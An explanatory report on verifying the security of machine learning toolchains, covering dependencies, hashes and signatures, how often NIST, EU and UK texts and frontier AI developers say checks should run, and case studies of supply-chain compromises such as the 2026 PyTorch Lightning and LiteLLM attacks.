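# Verifying the security of machine learning toolchains, and how often to do it

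## What is an ML toolchain, and what does verifying its security mean?

A machine learning (ML) toolchain is the software and services used to build, train, test, release and run an AI model. Each part, such as a library, driver, build script or security scanner, is a component. Outsiders write most of the components, and the team that trains a model seldom reads their code. Verifying the toolchain's security means gathering evidence that its components are genuine and free of hostile code and known flaws, and doing so again as they change. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), written for the US standards body NIST, recommends doing this "at a frequency commensurate with risk".

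In that document, "toolchain" mostly means the automated tools that support secure development, such as a build pipeline, which tests, builds and publishes software whenever the code changes. The wider meaning is more useful for security because an attacker can also get in through a framework, a driver or the software that runs the finished model.

ML toolchains contain a lot of software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies are known to use in production. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. With indirect dependencies included, the full set comes to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The dependencies contain nearly four times as many lines as the 48 projects themselves. A given company will run a different and perhaps smaller selection, but the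 count also leaves out GPU drivers and the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

### One fine-tuning job, from laptop to running model

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer its customers' questions. It picks an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples.

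A developer begins on a laptop with a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands. The agent drafts a training script and installs the packages the script needs from PyPI, Python's public package registry. These include PyTorch, the framework that does the numerical work of training, and PEFT, a library for adapting an existing model with little compute by training a small set of extra weights.

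The laptop is too weak for training, so the job runs on a cluster of machines with GPUs. The developer saves the script to the company's code repository, which starts the build pipeline. The pipeline runs the tests and packs the script, the Python packages and the system libraries into a container image, a bundle that other machines can run without installing each part. Most teams start from a prebuilt base image, such as one that NVIDIA publishes. When NVIDIA patches that image, the change reaches every training job and serving system that the company next builds on it. The pipeline also holds the access keys for publishing packages and images and for starting jobs on the cluster.

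On the cluster, PyTorch calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on its GPUs, and CUDA relies on the GPU driver, which controls the hardware. If the job uses several GPUs, another NVIDIA library, NCCL, exchanges results between them. A model loader, usually the transformers library from the company Hugging Face, fetches the base model from the company's public hub and loads it into memory. An experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases records the settings, the dataset and the results. Losing this record is worse than losing an ordinary build log because two training runs with identical inputs produce different weights, so nobody can recover a model's history by running the job again.

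The job produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. The pipeline copies the adapter to a model registry. A serving engine such as vLLM loads the base model and the adapter and answers requests over the network, often behind a gateway that sends each request to one of several models or outside providers. The company may retrain the next month with newer versions of much of the software.

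### Dependencies, hashes, signatures and CVE numbers

A dependency is a component that other software needs to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, and together they form a tree. In an example from *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026), the Python package scppin depends on igraph, which includes a copy of libxml2, a library for reading XML files. Anyone who installs scppin also gets libxml2, probably without knowing it. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement of ten package ecosystems, in which one declared dependency expanded to a median of eight to ten further packages.

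A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one letter, or one bit in a file of many gigabytes, produces an unrelated hash.

Pinning uses this to fix a component to one exact version. In a Python project, the developer can write `FooProject == 1.2` in the list of required packages and add the expected hash. The installer, pip, then compares the downloaded file with that hash and stops if they differ. pip's *Secure installs* page explains that pip does not check for remote tampering by default, and that installing a package can involve running code from it. Once the developer turns hash checking on, pip normally requires a hash for every package in the dependency tree, because an attacker could otherwise use one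 that lacks it. PyPI supplies a hash with each download, but it comes from the same place as the file. That hash can reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the file on the server can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature adds information about who released the file. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. For example, a model developer might sign its weights so that a customer can tell that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

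A CVE number identifies a publicly listed flaw. The libxml2 flaw is CVE-2025-6021, where 2025 is the year and 6021 is a serial number. A flaw can be listed only after somebody has found and reported it, which often takes years. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined the software behind 52 open-source language models. Half of the flaws in the packages these projects use had stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Of the projects that listed their dependencies in a file, 75.8% included at least one package version with a flaw that is now public.

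### Three questions that a check can answer

Security checks on a component answer one or more of these questions:

1. Is this the component that its maker released?
2. Does it contain a known flaw?
3. Does it contain hostile code?

People tend to run them together under the word "safe", yet a component can do well on one and badly on another.

In the igraph case, a genuine component has a known flaw. The affected versions are exactly what igraph's maintainers released, so they pass a hash or signature check, but they include a library with an accidental flaw. How much the flaw matters depends on the software around it. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* examined 3,831 packages that pin a dependency with this sort of flaw and found that only 312 could reach the flawed code.

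A genuine component can also be malicious. An attacker who takes over a build pipeline can add malicious code to a release that still carries a valid signature, because the legitimate build system produced the file. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LiteLLM, a gateway library whose backdoored release stole cloud credentials in early 2026. A scanner that looks up CVE numbers would not normally detect such an attack in its first hours, because no one would have reported it yet.

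A file can also fail a hash check without having been tampered with. If a company compiles PyTorch from the published source code with its own settings, the resulting file will not match the maker's hash, although it may contain no hostile code and no flaws beyond those in the official file. Even official files can cause a false alarm, because a package often comes in separate builds for different platforms, each with its own hash, and a developer may have listed only one. A mismatch is a good reason to stop the installation and investigate, but it does not prove an attack.

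Security also depends on who made the component. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) describes an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds a malicious script and uploads the result under a new account as an improved version. The user receives exactly what the attacker uploaded, and the script has no CVE number, so the user would notice the problem only by searching for hostile code or doubting the uploader.

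Trained weights are harder to check than ordinary software. An outsider can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and compare hashes, which exposes anything a compromised build machine added. Training does not repeat exactly, so a second run on clean machines gives different weights even when nobody tampered with the first. The hash of a model file therefore identifies the file but can't be used to verify how it was produced.

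### Why ML toolchains attract attackers

Credentials are probably an attacker's most immediate target. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiment trackers hold data and credentials, and that malicious code in a gateway library is in the path of every request. The build pipeline may hold keys to the package, model and container registries and to the production cluster. An attacker who controls the pipeline can then alter the company's own releases.

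ML software also runs on expensive hardware, often with wide privileges. Anyone who can reach an unprotected serving engine can use its GPUs for free and, in some cases, copy the model or run commands on the machine. Several of these programs leave protection to the operator. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy servers that record attacks, gives two examples. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network. Ray, which spreads work over many machines, has a control dashboard with no login because it is meant to run behind a firewall. The same paper cites a study of 320,102 language model services exposed to the internet, which found that missing authentication and encryption were widespread.

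The software is young and changes quickly, which gives attackers frequent new releases to hide malicious code in and makes defenders' records unreliable. To check whether version 2.3 has a known flaw, a vulnerability scanner needs to work out whether it comes before or after the version that fixed the flaw. Yang and colleagues found AI projects that use build numbers such as b7824, development labels such as 2.3.dev, or a "latest" tag that points to a different file from one week to the next. Ordinary scanners either fail on such labels or interpret them incorrectly.

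Finally, loading a model can run a program. Many PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. SafeTensors is a safer format, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common on Hugging Face in March 2025 and that their monthly downloads were rising. Some models with unusual designs also come with Python files that the loader must run. If the user sets the option `trust_remote_code=True`, the loader runs these files with the user's full privileges. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including that of the well-known DeepSeek-R1.

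Models flagged as unsafe still appear in public code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database lists as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the names in the code of more than 5,000 repositories. A name in a file does not show that anyone ran the model, and an automated flag does not prove that the model is malicious. More tellingly, the researchers extracted recurring patterns from the code around these names in Python files, excluding tests, and saw no step that checked where a model came from.

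The consequences can go beyond theft. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes flaws in development toolchains in its category of AI security risks. One possible result it lists is manipulation that leads the AI system to behave unsafely.

### Periodic checks, event-triggered checks and continuous monitoring

The answers to the three questions go out of date at different speeds. If a file matched its maker's hash in January and has not changed, it still matches in June. A flaw in that unchanged file can become known overnight, when someone publishes a new CVE. A researcher can overturn a scan result of "no hostile code" at any time by finding something the scanner missed.

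A periodic check runs at fixed intervals. For the fine-tuning job above, the company might compare every installed version with the CVE list each night, and review each quarter who holds the pipeline's access keys. An event-triggered check runs in response to a specific event, such as a developer installing a package, someone editing the build script, or a supplier publishing an advisory. Continuous monitoring tracks the systems as they run, and might raise an alert when a training job connects to an unfamiliar address. In NIST's glossary entry for *ongoing assessment and authorization*, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so it allows for pauses.

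Booth and colleagues recommend all three for AI development: verifying outside components before use and retesting a model after retraining, auditing models periodically, and continuously monitoring the systems that hold models, weights and training data.

Security checks run at different times cannot easily replace one another. A Python package can run code during installation, so a malicious one may have sent off the developer's keys hours before the nightly scan begins. Checking for malicious packages is therefore more useful before the install, but a check at that point cannot detect a flaw that is disclosed only later. Monitoring may catch the stolen keys leaving the network, whichever package took them, but only after the code has run. It may also miss code that alters a model's weights, which may cause no unusual traffic.

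## What do official rules ask, and what do AI developers say they do?

NIST's advice on toolchains is one item, PO.3.2.R2, in a long table of security practices. "PO" stands for "Prepare the Organization", one of four groups of practices. Practice PO.3 is to set up toolchains that support secure development, and task PO.3.2 is to deploy, operate and maintain them securely. "R2" marks the second recommendation for AI developers under that task. A recommendation is something an organisation should do, while an item marked "C" is only something to consider.

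Booth and colleagues give PO.3.2 their top priority rating, "High", meaning it is critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. The ratings are a starting point, and organisations can set their own. According to a note on a neighbouring task, automated toolchains will ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing model development. That helps to explain PO.3.2, because if scanners and build pipelines do most of the checking, a fault in one undermines every check that relies on it.

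Other entries in the table are more specific about timing. Task PO.5.3, also rated "High", is to continuously monitor how software behaves in development environments and send an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. Related recommendations extend continuous monitoring to training pipelines, changes to the model registry, and passwords or keys left in plain text.

Recommendation PS.1.3.R4 has nearly the same wording as the toolchain recommendation, PO.3.2.R2. It calls for "additional risk-proportionate cybersecurity practices" around model weights, and the developer again judges what the risk warrants. But it lists measures to choose from: encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and machines with no network connection. PO.3.2.R2 has no such list, so developers have to work out how to verify their toolchains as well as how often.

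### Building a model and running one

The document is a voluntary "community profile", which adapts NIST's general Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to one field. Booth and colleagues describe it as "not a checklist to follow" and expect organisations to adapt or omit items after weighing risk, cost and feasibility. A company can therefore leave out the toolchain recommendation and still claim to use the profile.

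The profile covers sourcing data for a model, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating it, and building it into other software. It does not cover deployment or operation. In the fine-tuning job described earlier, PyTorch, the build pipeline and the model loader are clearly in scope while the company is training its model. Choosing and testing a serving engine is probably in scope too, as part of building the model into a product. Once the engine and the gateway are handling customer requests, the profile no longer clearly applies, even though they may share libraries with the training cluster. This gap matters because much of the use of gateway libraries such as LiteLLM occurs at this stage.

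### What the general framework adds

The profile describes what to do and leaves the "how" to examples in the SSDF itself. In the latest draft of that framework, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, give nine examples for PO.3.2. Two of them come close to a method for verifying a toolchain:

- continuously monitor tools and their logs for security problems, including unusual behaviour;
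- regularly verify the integrity of each tool and check its provenance, meaning the record of where it came from and how its maker built it.

Other examples are assessing a tool's security when acquiring it, replacing or updating vulnerable tools, and making builds reproducible, so that someone else can repeat a build and get the same file. Together, these relate to all three questions from the previous section.

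The draft does not define "regularly". For some other tasks, it suggests intervals: an organisation might review its security requirements at least once a year, or sooner after a major incident, and review staff roles annually. It advises organisations to decide for themselves how often to audit the records that security tools produce. The draft describes any stated frequency as "notional", so even the annual reviews are illustrations, but it is still odd that it gives no such illustration for checking a compiler.

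PO.6, a new practice in the draft, is closer to an event-triggered check. Organizations would improve their development environments as threats change, for example by adding a scanner for malicious content in suppliers' files after an incident or a threat report. *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices* describes a project in which NIST is preparing demonstrations of SSDF tasks in modern build pipelines, using commercially available products. NIST took comments on it until April 24, 2026.

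### Are these documents still current?

Version 1.2 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework still appears to be a draft. Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), gave NIST until December 1, 2025 to publish a preliminary update and another 120 days after publication to finish it. Booth and colleagues published the draft on December 17, so the final version was due by April 16, 2026. Three days before that deadline, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as final. The draft is also the newest item in NIST's list of announcements about the framework.

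NIST wrote the AI profile to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A copy of the project page from that month, NIST (2025), still described the profile as supporting the order. By April 2026 NIST had removed that sentence but kept the profile, which it lists as "Final". The revocation did not take away NIST's authority to issue the profile, because the agency develops such guidelines under a 2014 law on federal information security. However, the profile defines its main audience, the producers of "generative AI and dual-use foundation models", by reference to the revoked order.

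### From federal attestation to agency discretion

For a few years, US purchasing rules gave the SSDF more force than a voluntary framework normally has. Federal agencies had to obtain a signed declaration from a software producer before using certain third-party software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that producers attested to their own practices on a common form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Among other things, the producer declared that it ran automated checks for vulnerabilities on an ongoing basis and before each release, but the rule, though binding, did not set an interval in days.

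A self-attestation is also weak evidence, because the company is describing its own conduct. An executive order of January 2025 included a plan for CISA to compare a sample of attestations with supporting material. Executive Order 14306 deleted that plan five months later.

In January 2026, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, withdrew the requirement in a memorandum to all agencies, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the form, and they may require suppliers by contract to provide a current software bill of materials (a list of the product's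 components) on request. The memorandum sets no frequency for security checks. An AI company that sells to several agencies could now face detailed questions about its toolchain from one and none from another.

### European and international texts

The most specific interval is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has declined.

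According to the copy of the chapter in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to giving only necessary software and people access to unreleased model weights, and to checking these permissions at least every six months. This applies to the toolchain because a training framework or serving engine needs access to the weights. But the review only checks permissions, so software approved in January could receive a malicious update in February and still pass in July because the company needs it and trusts its name.

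Several other measures in the code would help protect a toolchain. A security team, an automated review or both must examine any software interface that can reach the weights. Signatories commit to check training data for signs of tampering, to install tools that detect intrusions on all networks and devices, and to apply software updates regularly. The code calls for "regular" outside security reviews where a company lacks the expertise, and for "frequent" red-teaming, in which experts attack the company's systems with its permission. It sets no frequency for either, and its list of security measures has no item on verifying libraries, compilers or build pipelines.

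The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU, which includes much commercial software. They must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, and draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top level of dependencies. They must also carry out "effective and regular" tests of their products' security. Most of these duties begin in December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The act mostly excludes models offered purely as an online service and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Much of a typical ML toolchain is open-source software of this kind.

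Europe also has a standard specifically for AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles, the seventh of which is "Secure the supply chain". The standard covers design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, so it applies to running a model as well as building one. It exempts academics who create AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, but a standard of this kind binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it.

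techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to two earlier documents. One is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government justified partly by arguing that companies in the AI supply chain need to know what baseline security to provide. In that code, developers and operators are to follow secure supply chain processes for their software, at no stated interval. The other is a set of guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published in 2023 with partner agencies from many countries. Those guidelines advise developers to assess and monitor their AI supply chains throughout a system's life, and again they contain no schedule.

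| Text | Applies to | What it covers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profile, Booth and colleagues | AI developers and buyers, voluntarily | Security of toolchains | "Commensurate with risk" |
| Draft SSDF 1.2, Booth and colleagues | Software producers, voluntarily | Integrity and provenance of each tool | "Regularly" |
| Federal memorandum, Vought | US agencies; suppliers only through contracts | Suppliers' security, by each agency's own method | None |
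| EU general-purpose AI code, artificialintelligenceact.eu | Signatories with the most advanced models | Permission of software and people to reach unreleased weights | At least every six months |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling digital products in the EU | Third-party components; product security | "Regular" tests |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | Adopters, or suppliers whose contracts require it | Supply chain security | No fixed interval |
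| NCSC and CISA guidelines | AI developers, as advice | AI supply chains | Throughout the life cycle |

### What frontier developers publish

The leading AI companies describe toolchain security in general terms, usually within policies about dangerous capabilities. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is among the more detailed. For models at its third safety level, the company planned to secure the systems and software it uses to develop models so that only trusted code and hardware would enter the process. It expected to use measures such as a software inventory, file integrity checks, and binary authorisation, which stops a machine from running any program the company has not approved. When Anthropic activated this level the same month, it reported more than 100 security controls, including binary authorisation and a rule that two people must approve access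 to model weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 includes secure development, supply chain security and independent audits among its security controls for highly capable models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using levels taken from RAND, a US research institute.

RAND's levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), and each is defined by the attacker a company should be able to withstand. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against professional hackers who pick easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop the intelligence services of leading states, with level 5 reserved for their highest-priority operations. The researchers judged in 2024 that no company could reach level 5 without government help.

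Supply chain attacks are one of the nine groups of attack that RAND considers, so a company aiming for a higher level has to examine the software and hardware it buys more closely. This helps explain "risk" in NIST's recommendation, because a company worried about a foreign intelligence service has reason to check more than one worried about petty thieves. RAND focuses mainly on theft, so its analysis largely leaves out attackers who use a compromised library to alter a model's behaviour without copying the weights. The levels also don't specify how often to check.

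These are stated policies, and there is little outside evidence that the companies follow them. None of the three company frameworks includes an interval for rechecking libraries or build tools, so even an outsider with full access would have no commitment to test. Anthropic and OpenAI commission SOC 2 audits, in which an outside firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. Customers can usually read the results only under a confidentiality agreement. Such an audit might confirm that a company carried out the weekly checks it had planned, but it would not establish that weekly checks were frequent enough.

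Nguyen, Le and Babar's observation that origin checks were missing is more direct evidence of practice, but it comes from public code. A frontier developer's internal systems may be much better or no better.

### Should the recommendation include a number?

The main argument for leaving the frequency open is that organisations differ. The draft SSDF covers producers of any size and any kind of software, from office programs to industrial control systems. A university group that fine-tunes a small public model on public data has little for an attacker to steal, while a company with unreleased weights and keys to thousands of GPUs has a great deal. No single interval would be strict enough for the company without wasting the university group's time. Vought makes the same point about federal agencies, writing that there is no "one-size-fits-all method" of assuring security.

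Requiring a fixed frequency can also do harm. Companies tend to treat a minimum as a target, so a rule of "at least quarterly" might lead a team that would have checked every night to check less often. A single frequency would also suit some checks badly, such as the search for hostile code before an install, which is needed whenever something is installed.

The argument against PO.3.2.R2 is that no developer can fail to meet it. A developer could verify its build pipeline once every three years, explain that it considers the risk low, and contradict nothing in the wording. The same organisation chooses the frequency and method, assesses the risk, and bears the cost of checking, which gives it a motive to find the risk small. Buyers have no firmer standard to rely on. In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues suggest that buyers and producers agree in writing who is responsible for each task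 and how each party will attest that it has done its part, but a producer could sign such an attestation for the toolchain item after almost any amount of checking.

The case against seems stronger, because a rule can be testable without giving everyone the same number. The EU code's "at least every six months" is a minimum frequency, and a signatory that faces more risk can check more often. NIST could also keep its present wording and require organisations to document which parts of the toolchain they check, how, how often or after what events, and why they consider that sufficient. A developer would then fail if it had no schedule, could not justify its schedule, or had records showing that it skipped checks. Much of this is already in the SSDF, where task PO.3.3 is to configure tools to leave evidence of the security work they support. The SSDF would still need to require developers to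 set the interval in advance, so that a buyer or an auditor can compare the evidence with it.

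## How have AI toolchains been compromised?

Most of the well-documented attacks on AI toolchains have gone through PyPI. An attacker gets a malicious release of a popular package onto the registry, and laptops and build pipelines install it automatically until someone notices. In the six cases below, the attackers got in by different routes, but most of them wanted passwords, keys and tokens.

### Two early cases: torchtriton and Ultralytics

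PyTorch publishes an experimental build every night. In December 2022, the Linux version of these nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, and around December 25 an attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package. When developers installed a nightly build, pip searched both indexes and chose the PyPI copy. This technique, called dependency confusion, didn't require the attacker to break into any PyTorch system. People who used the stable releases were not affected.

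The code ran only if a program imported the triton module, which PyTorch did not do by default. When it ran, it sent out the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), its SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch's maintainers learned of the package on December 30, after more than 2,300 downloads. They renamed the dependency and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI under the old name. The uploader told reporters that the package was security research and that they had reported the weakness to Meta on December 29. Even if that is true, the package took far more data than was needed to demonstrate the weakness.

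In December 2024, an attacker compromised the build pipeline of Ultralytics, which makes a widely used library for detecting objects in images. The pipeline ran automated steps whenever an outsider proposed a code change, and one step copied the name of the outsider's branch into a command. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name was a command, and the pipeline ran it. This let the attacker plant altered files in the pipeline's cache, where it keeps files for reuse. The next official release included the altered files, although the source code on GitHub was still clean.

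The malicious version, 8.3.41, stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. Users noticed it and reported it on GitHub. The maintainers removed it and published 8.3.42 as a replacement, but that version contained the same malicious code, and they withdrew it about an hour later. Two days after that, the attacker published two more malicious versions directly to PyPI, using an old upload token that the project had not revoked. The malicious code in the first releases mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. Mining uses a lot of processing power, so users notice it more easily than a quick theft of keys.

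### PyTorch Lightning and xinference, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles much of the routine code in a PyTorch training job. On April 30, 2026, someone published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the same publisher uploaded both, 13 minutes apart. The last genuine release, 2.6.1, was three months old, so any project set to install the newest version would have installed a malicious one.

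The malicious code in PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 ran as soon as a program imported the library, which a training script normally does in its first few lines. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that three security firms, Socket, Aikido and StepSecurity, confirmed the attack the same day. PyPI quarantined the whole project, so for a while nobody could install even the clean versions from there. A team that relied on PyPI for every build would have had to stop work or find a copy elsewhere.

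The malware stole developers' credentials and could use them to spread. Sonatype explains that it was designed to publish malicious versions of any repository a stolen token could reach.

The maintainers have not said publicly how the attacker gained publishing access. They revoked and replaced all the internal credentials connected with their release process, according to their advisory, which is reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In pytorch-lightning*. This is consistent with a stolen credential but doesn't prove that one was used. They told users to assume that the affected environment was compromised, replace every key it might have exposed, rebuild the system from a clean state, and pin the library to version 2.6.1.

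The advisory also has a CVE number, CVE-2026-44484, so a malicious release can end up in the same lists as accidental flaws, though it may take a while. One record of the attack in OSV, a public database that vulnerability scanners consult, dates from June 29, two months after the maintainers' own notice (OSV, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions*, 2026).

Earlier in April, attackers put credential-stealing code into three releases of xinference, a program for running open-weight models on a company's own servers. As with Lightning, the code ran on import.

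### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM, the gateway library mentioned earlier, lets a program call more than 100 language model services in one format. Its server version keeps a company's keys for those services in a database, so an attacker who gets into that server can use every account behind it. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM after compromising the security scanner Trivy. The maintainers then moved releases to a separate repository and began signing their container images, among other things, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the October attack. The attacker in October got past these defences.

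The most detailed account is the maintainers' own, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen. The account begins on May 27, when someone mistakenly saved a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental internal tool in which AI agents proposed changes to code. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, and it still worked more than four months later.

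The agent platform needed a GitHub token to propose its changes, and the team had given it an unrestricted one from the account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On October 10, the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and copied this token, and could then change any of the organisation's repositories. GitHub usually requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when the changes are made with that type of token.

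The attacker then looked for more credentials. They added scripts to internal repositories to extract any secrets the build pipeline could read, and obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) also reports that similar scripts ran in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the malicious release. The attacker also got into several other internal systems, where they mainly searched for keys to paid AI models. On October 13, someone registered litellm.dev, an imitation of the project's real address, litellm.ai. The malware later sent stolen data to the imitation address.

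To publish a malicious version, the attacker had to change where the release pipeline got its source code. They first proposed a change to make it use a repository they controlled, but could not get the approvals that LiteLLM required. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. Wang calls this the noisier option. An alert on changes to those restrictions might have warned the maintainers before the release.

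The pipeline also needed two people to agree to a release. Normally, an authorised engineer starts the release and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that someone with an owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway, so keeping it would not necessarily have stopped the attack. Relaxing it probably made the attack easier to hide, as Wang believes the attacker used separate tokens to attract less attention in the logs.

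At about 11:40 UTC on October 21, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which contained malicious files. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that these files were not in the source code on GitHub, so a customer who read the public code before updating would not have found them.

The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Because pip is itself a Python program, running it would start the malware again, so Park tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the package. The release also contained a backdoor that could fetch and run further code, so replacing the stolen keys without cleaning the machine would not have been enough.

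The attack also affected container images. For a time, the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all led to the malicious image, so even a company that had chosen the "stable" label to be cautious got the malware. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry for paying users were not affected.

Researchers at the security company Upwind were the first to report the release. The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC, and PyPI had frozen it by 13:23. The images stayed on Docker Hub, a public container registry, until 14:20 because the maintainers had to wake the people who had access. The maintainers then removed all but one trusted account from their GitHub organisation and started revoking every token they had, because they assumed the attacker had copied them all.

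*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, or nearly 500 a minute. The number of infected machines is probably quite different, because the count includes automatic copying by build systems and mirrors (servers that keep a duplicate of PyPI). One download may also reach many machines if a company packs it into a container image.

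About four and a half hours after the upload, and less than three hours after PyPI froze the release, the attacker was already testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to. In a practice known as "LLMjacking", criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense or sell it to others. As of October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the malicious version, though victims of this kind of theft may not notice it until they are billed.

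The maintainers' first explanation was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, they believed the GitHub token had come from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was exposed to the internet. Two days later they published the account above and warned that some of their earlier updates had been inaccurate or incomplete. A company that had based its own review on the first explanation would have checked its logs instead of its old keys.

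### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026

Less than four weeks later, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Rami McCarthy, Scott Piper and Benjamin Read, 2026) describes the attack for Wiz. Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on November 17, and version 1.26.2 followed at 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30, so the malicious versions were available for at most 55 minutes. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* gives 45 minutes.

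As in the LiteLLM case, the malware ran whenever Python started. It looked for Hugging Face tokens and for credentials to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to build pipelines. The second version also requested short-lived identity tokens from GitHub. If a company has set up Azure to trust its GitHub pipeline, an attacker can exchange such a token for access to Azure without finding a stored password. Short-lived tokens are usually safer than permanent keys, but they don't help much while malicious code is running inside a pipeline that is allowed to request them.

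Version 1.26.2 used different file names from 1.26.1, so a team that searched its machines only for the files named in an early warning about 1.26.1 would have missed the later version. Checking records of which version each machine installed is more reliable, if the company keeps them.

How the attacker got in is still unconfirmed. Wiz researchers found no matching Python release in Microsoft's GitHub repository and no malicious code in its main branch. The attacker also uploaded only one of the two file types that Microsoft normally publishes together. This suggests that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, which would require permission to publish under that name. Attackers compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, earlier in 2026 after stealing its PyPI token, but Wiz has not linked the two attacks. On November 22, KBY Technologies wrote that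 Microsoft had not explained how the attack happened.

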